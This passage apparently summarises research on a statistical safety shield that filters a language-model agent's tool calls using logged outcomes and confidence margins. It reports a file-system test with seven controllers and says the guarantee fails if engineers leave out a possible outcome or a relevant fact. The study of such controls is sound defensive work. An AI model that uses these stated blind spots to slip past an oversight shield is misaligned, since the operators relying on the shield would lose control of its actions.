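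The agent can always stop and hand over to a human, so the procedure always ends with a shield that meets the limit. The margins make the procedure cautious. Suppose there are 100 combinations of situation and call, and the desired confidence is 95%. A call that might cause harm, but never did in 1,000 logged uses, still counts as having up to a 6.4% chance of harm. After 100,000 harmless uses, the figure is 0.64%.

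Like the proof of a program shield, the guarantee does not depend on the controller, so an operator can replace the language model without new calculations. In a file-system test, the shield guarded seven controllers, six of them built on language models, and none caused harm in 1,050 episodes. The shield remained safe when the sandbox contained a hazard that was missing from the logs, whereas a simpler method that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified a shield that failed. The guarantee does not hold if the engineers omit a possible outcome from their list, or if the chosen facts leave out something that affects what a call does.
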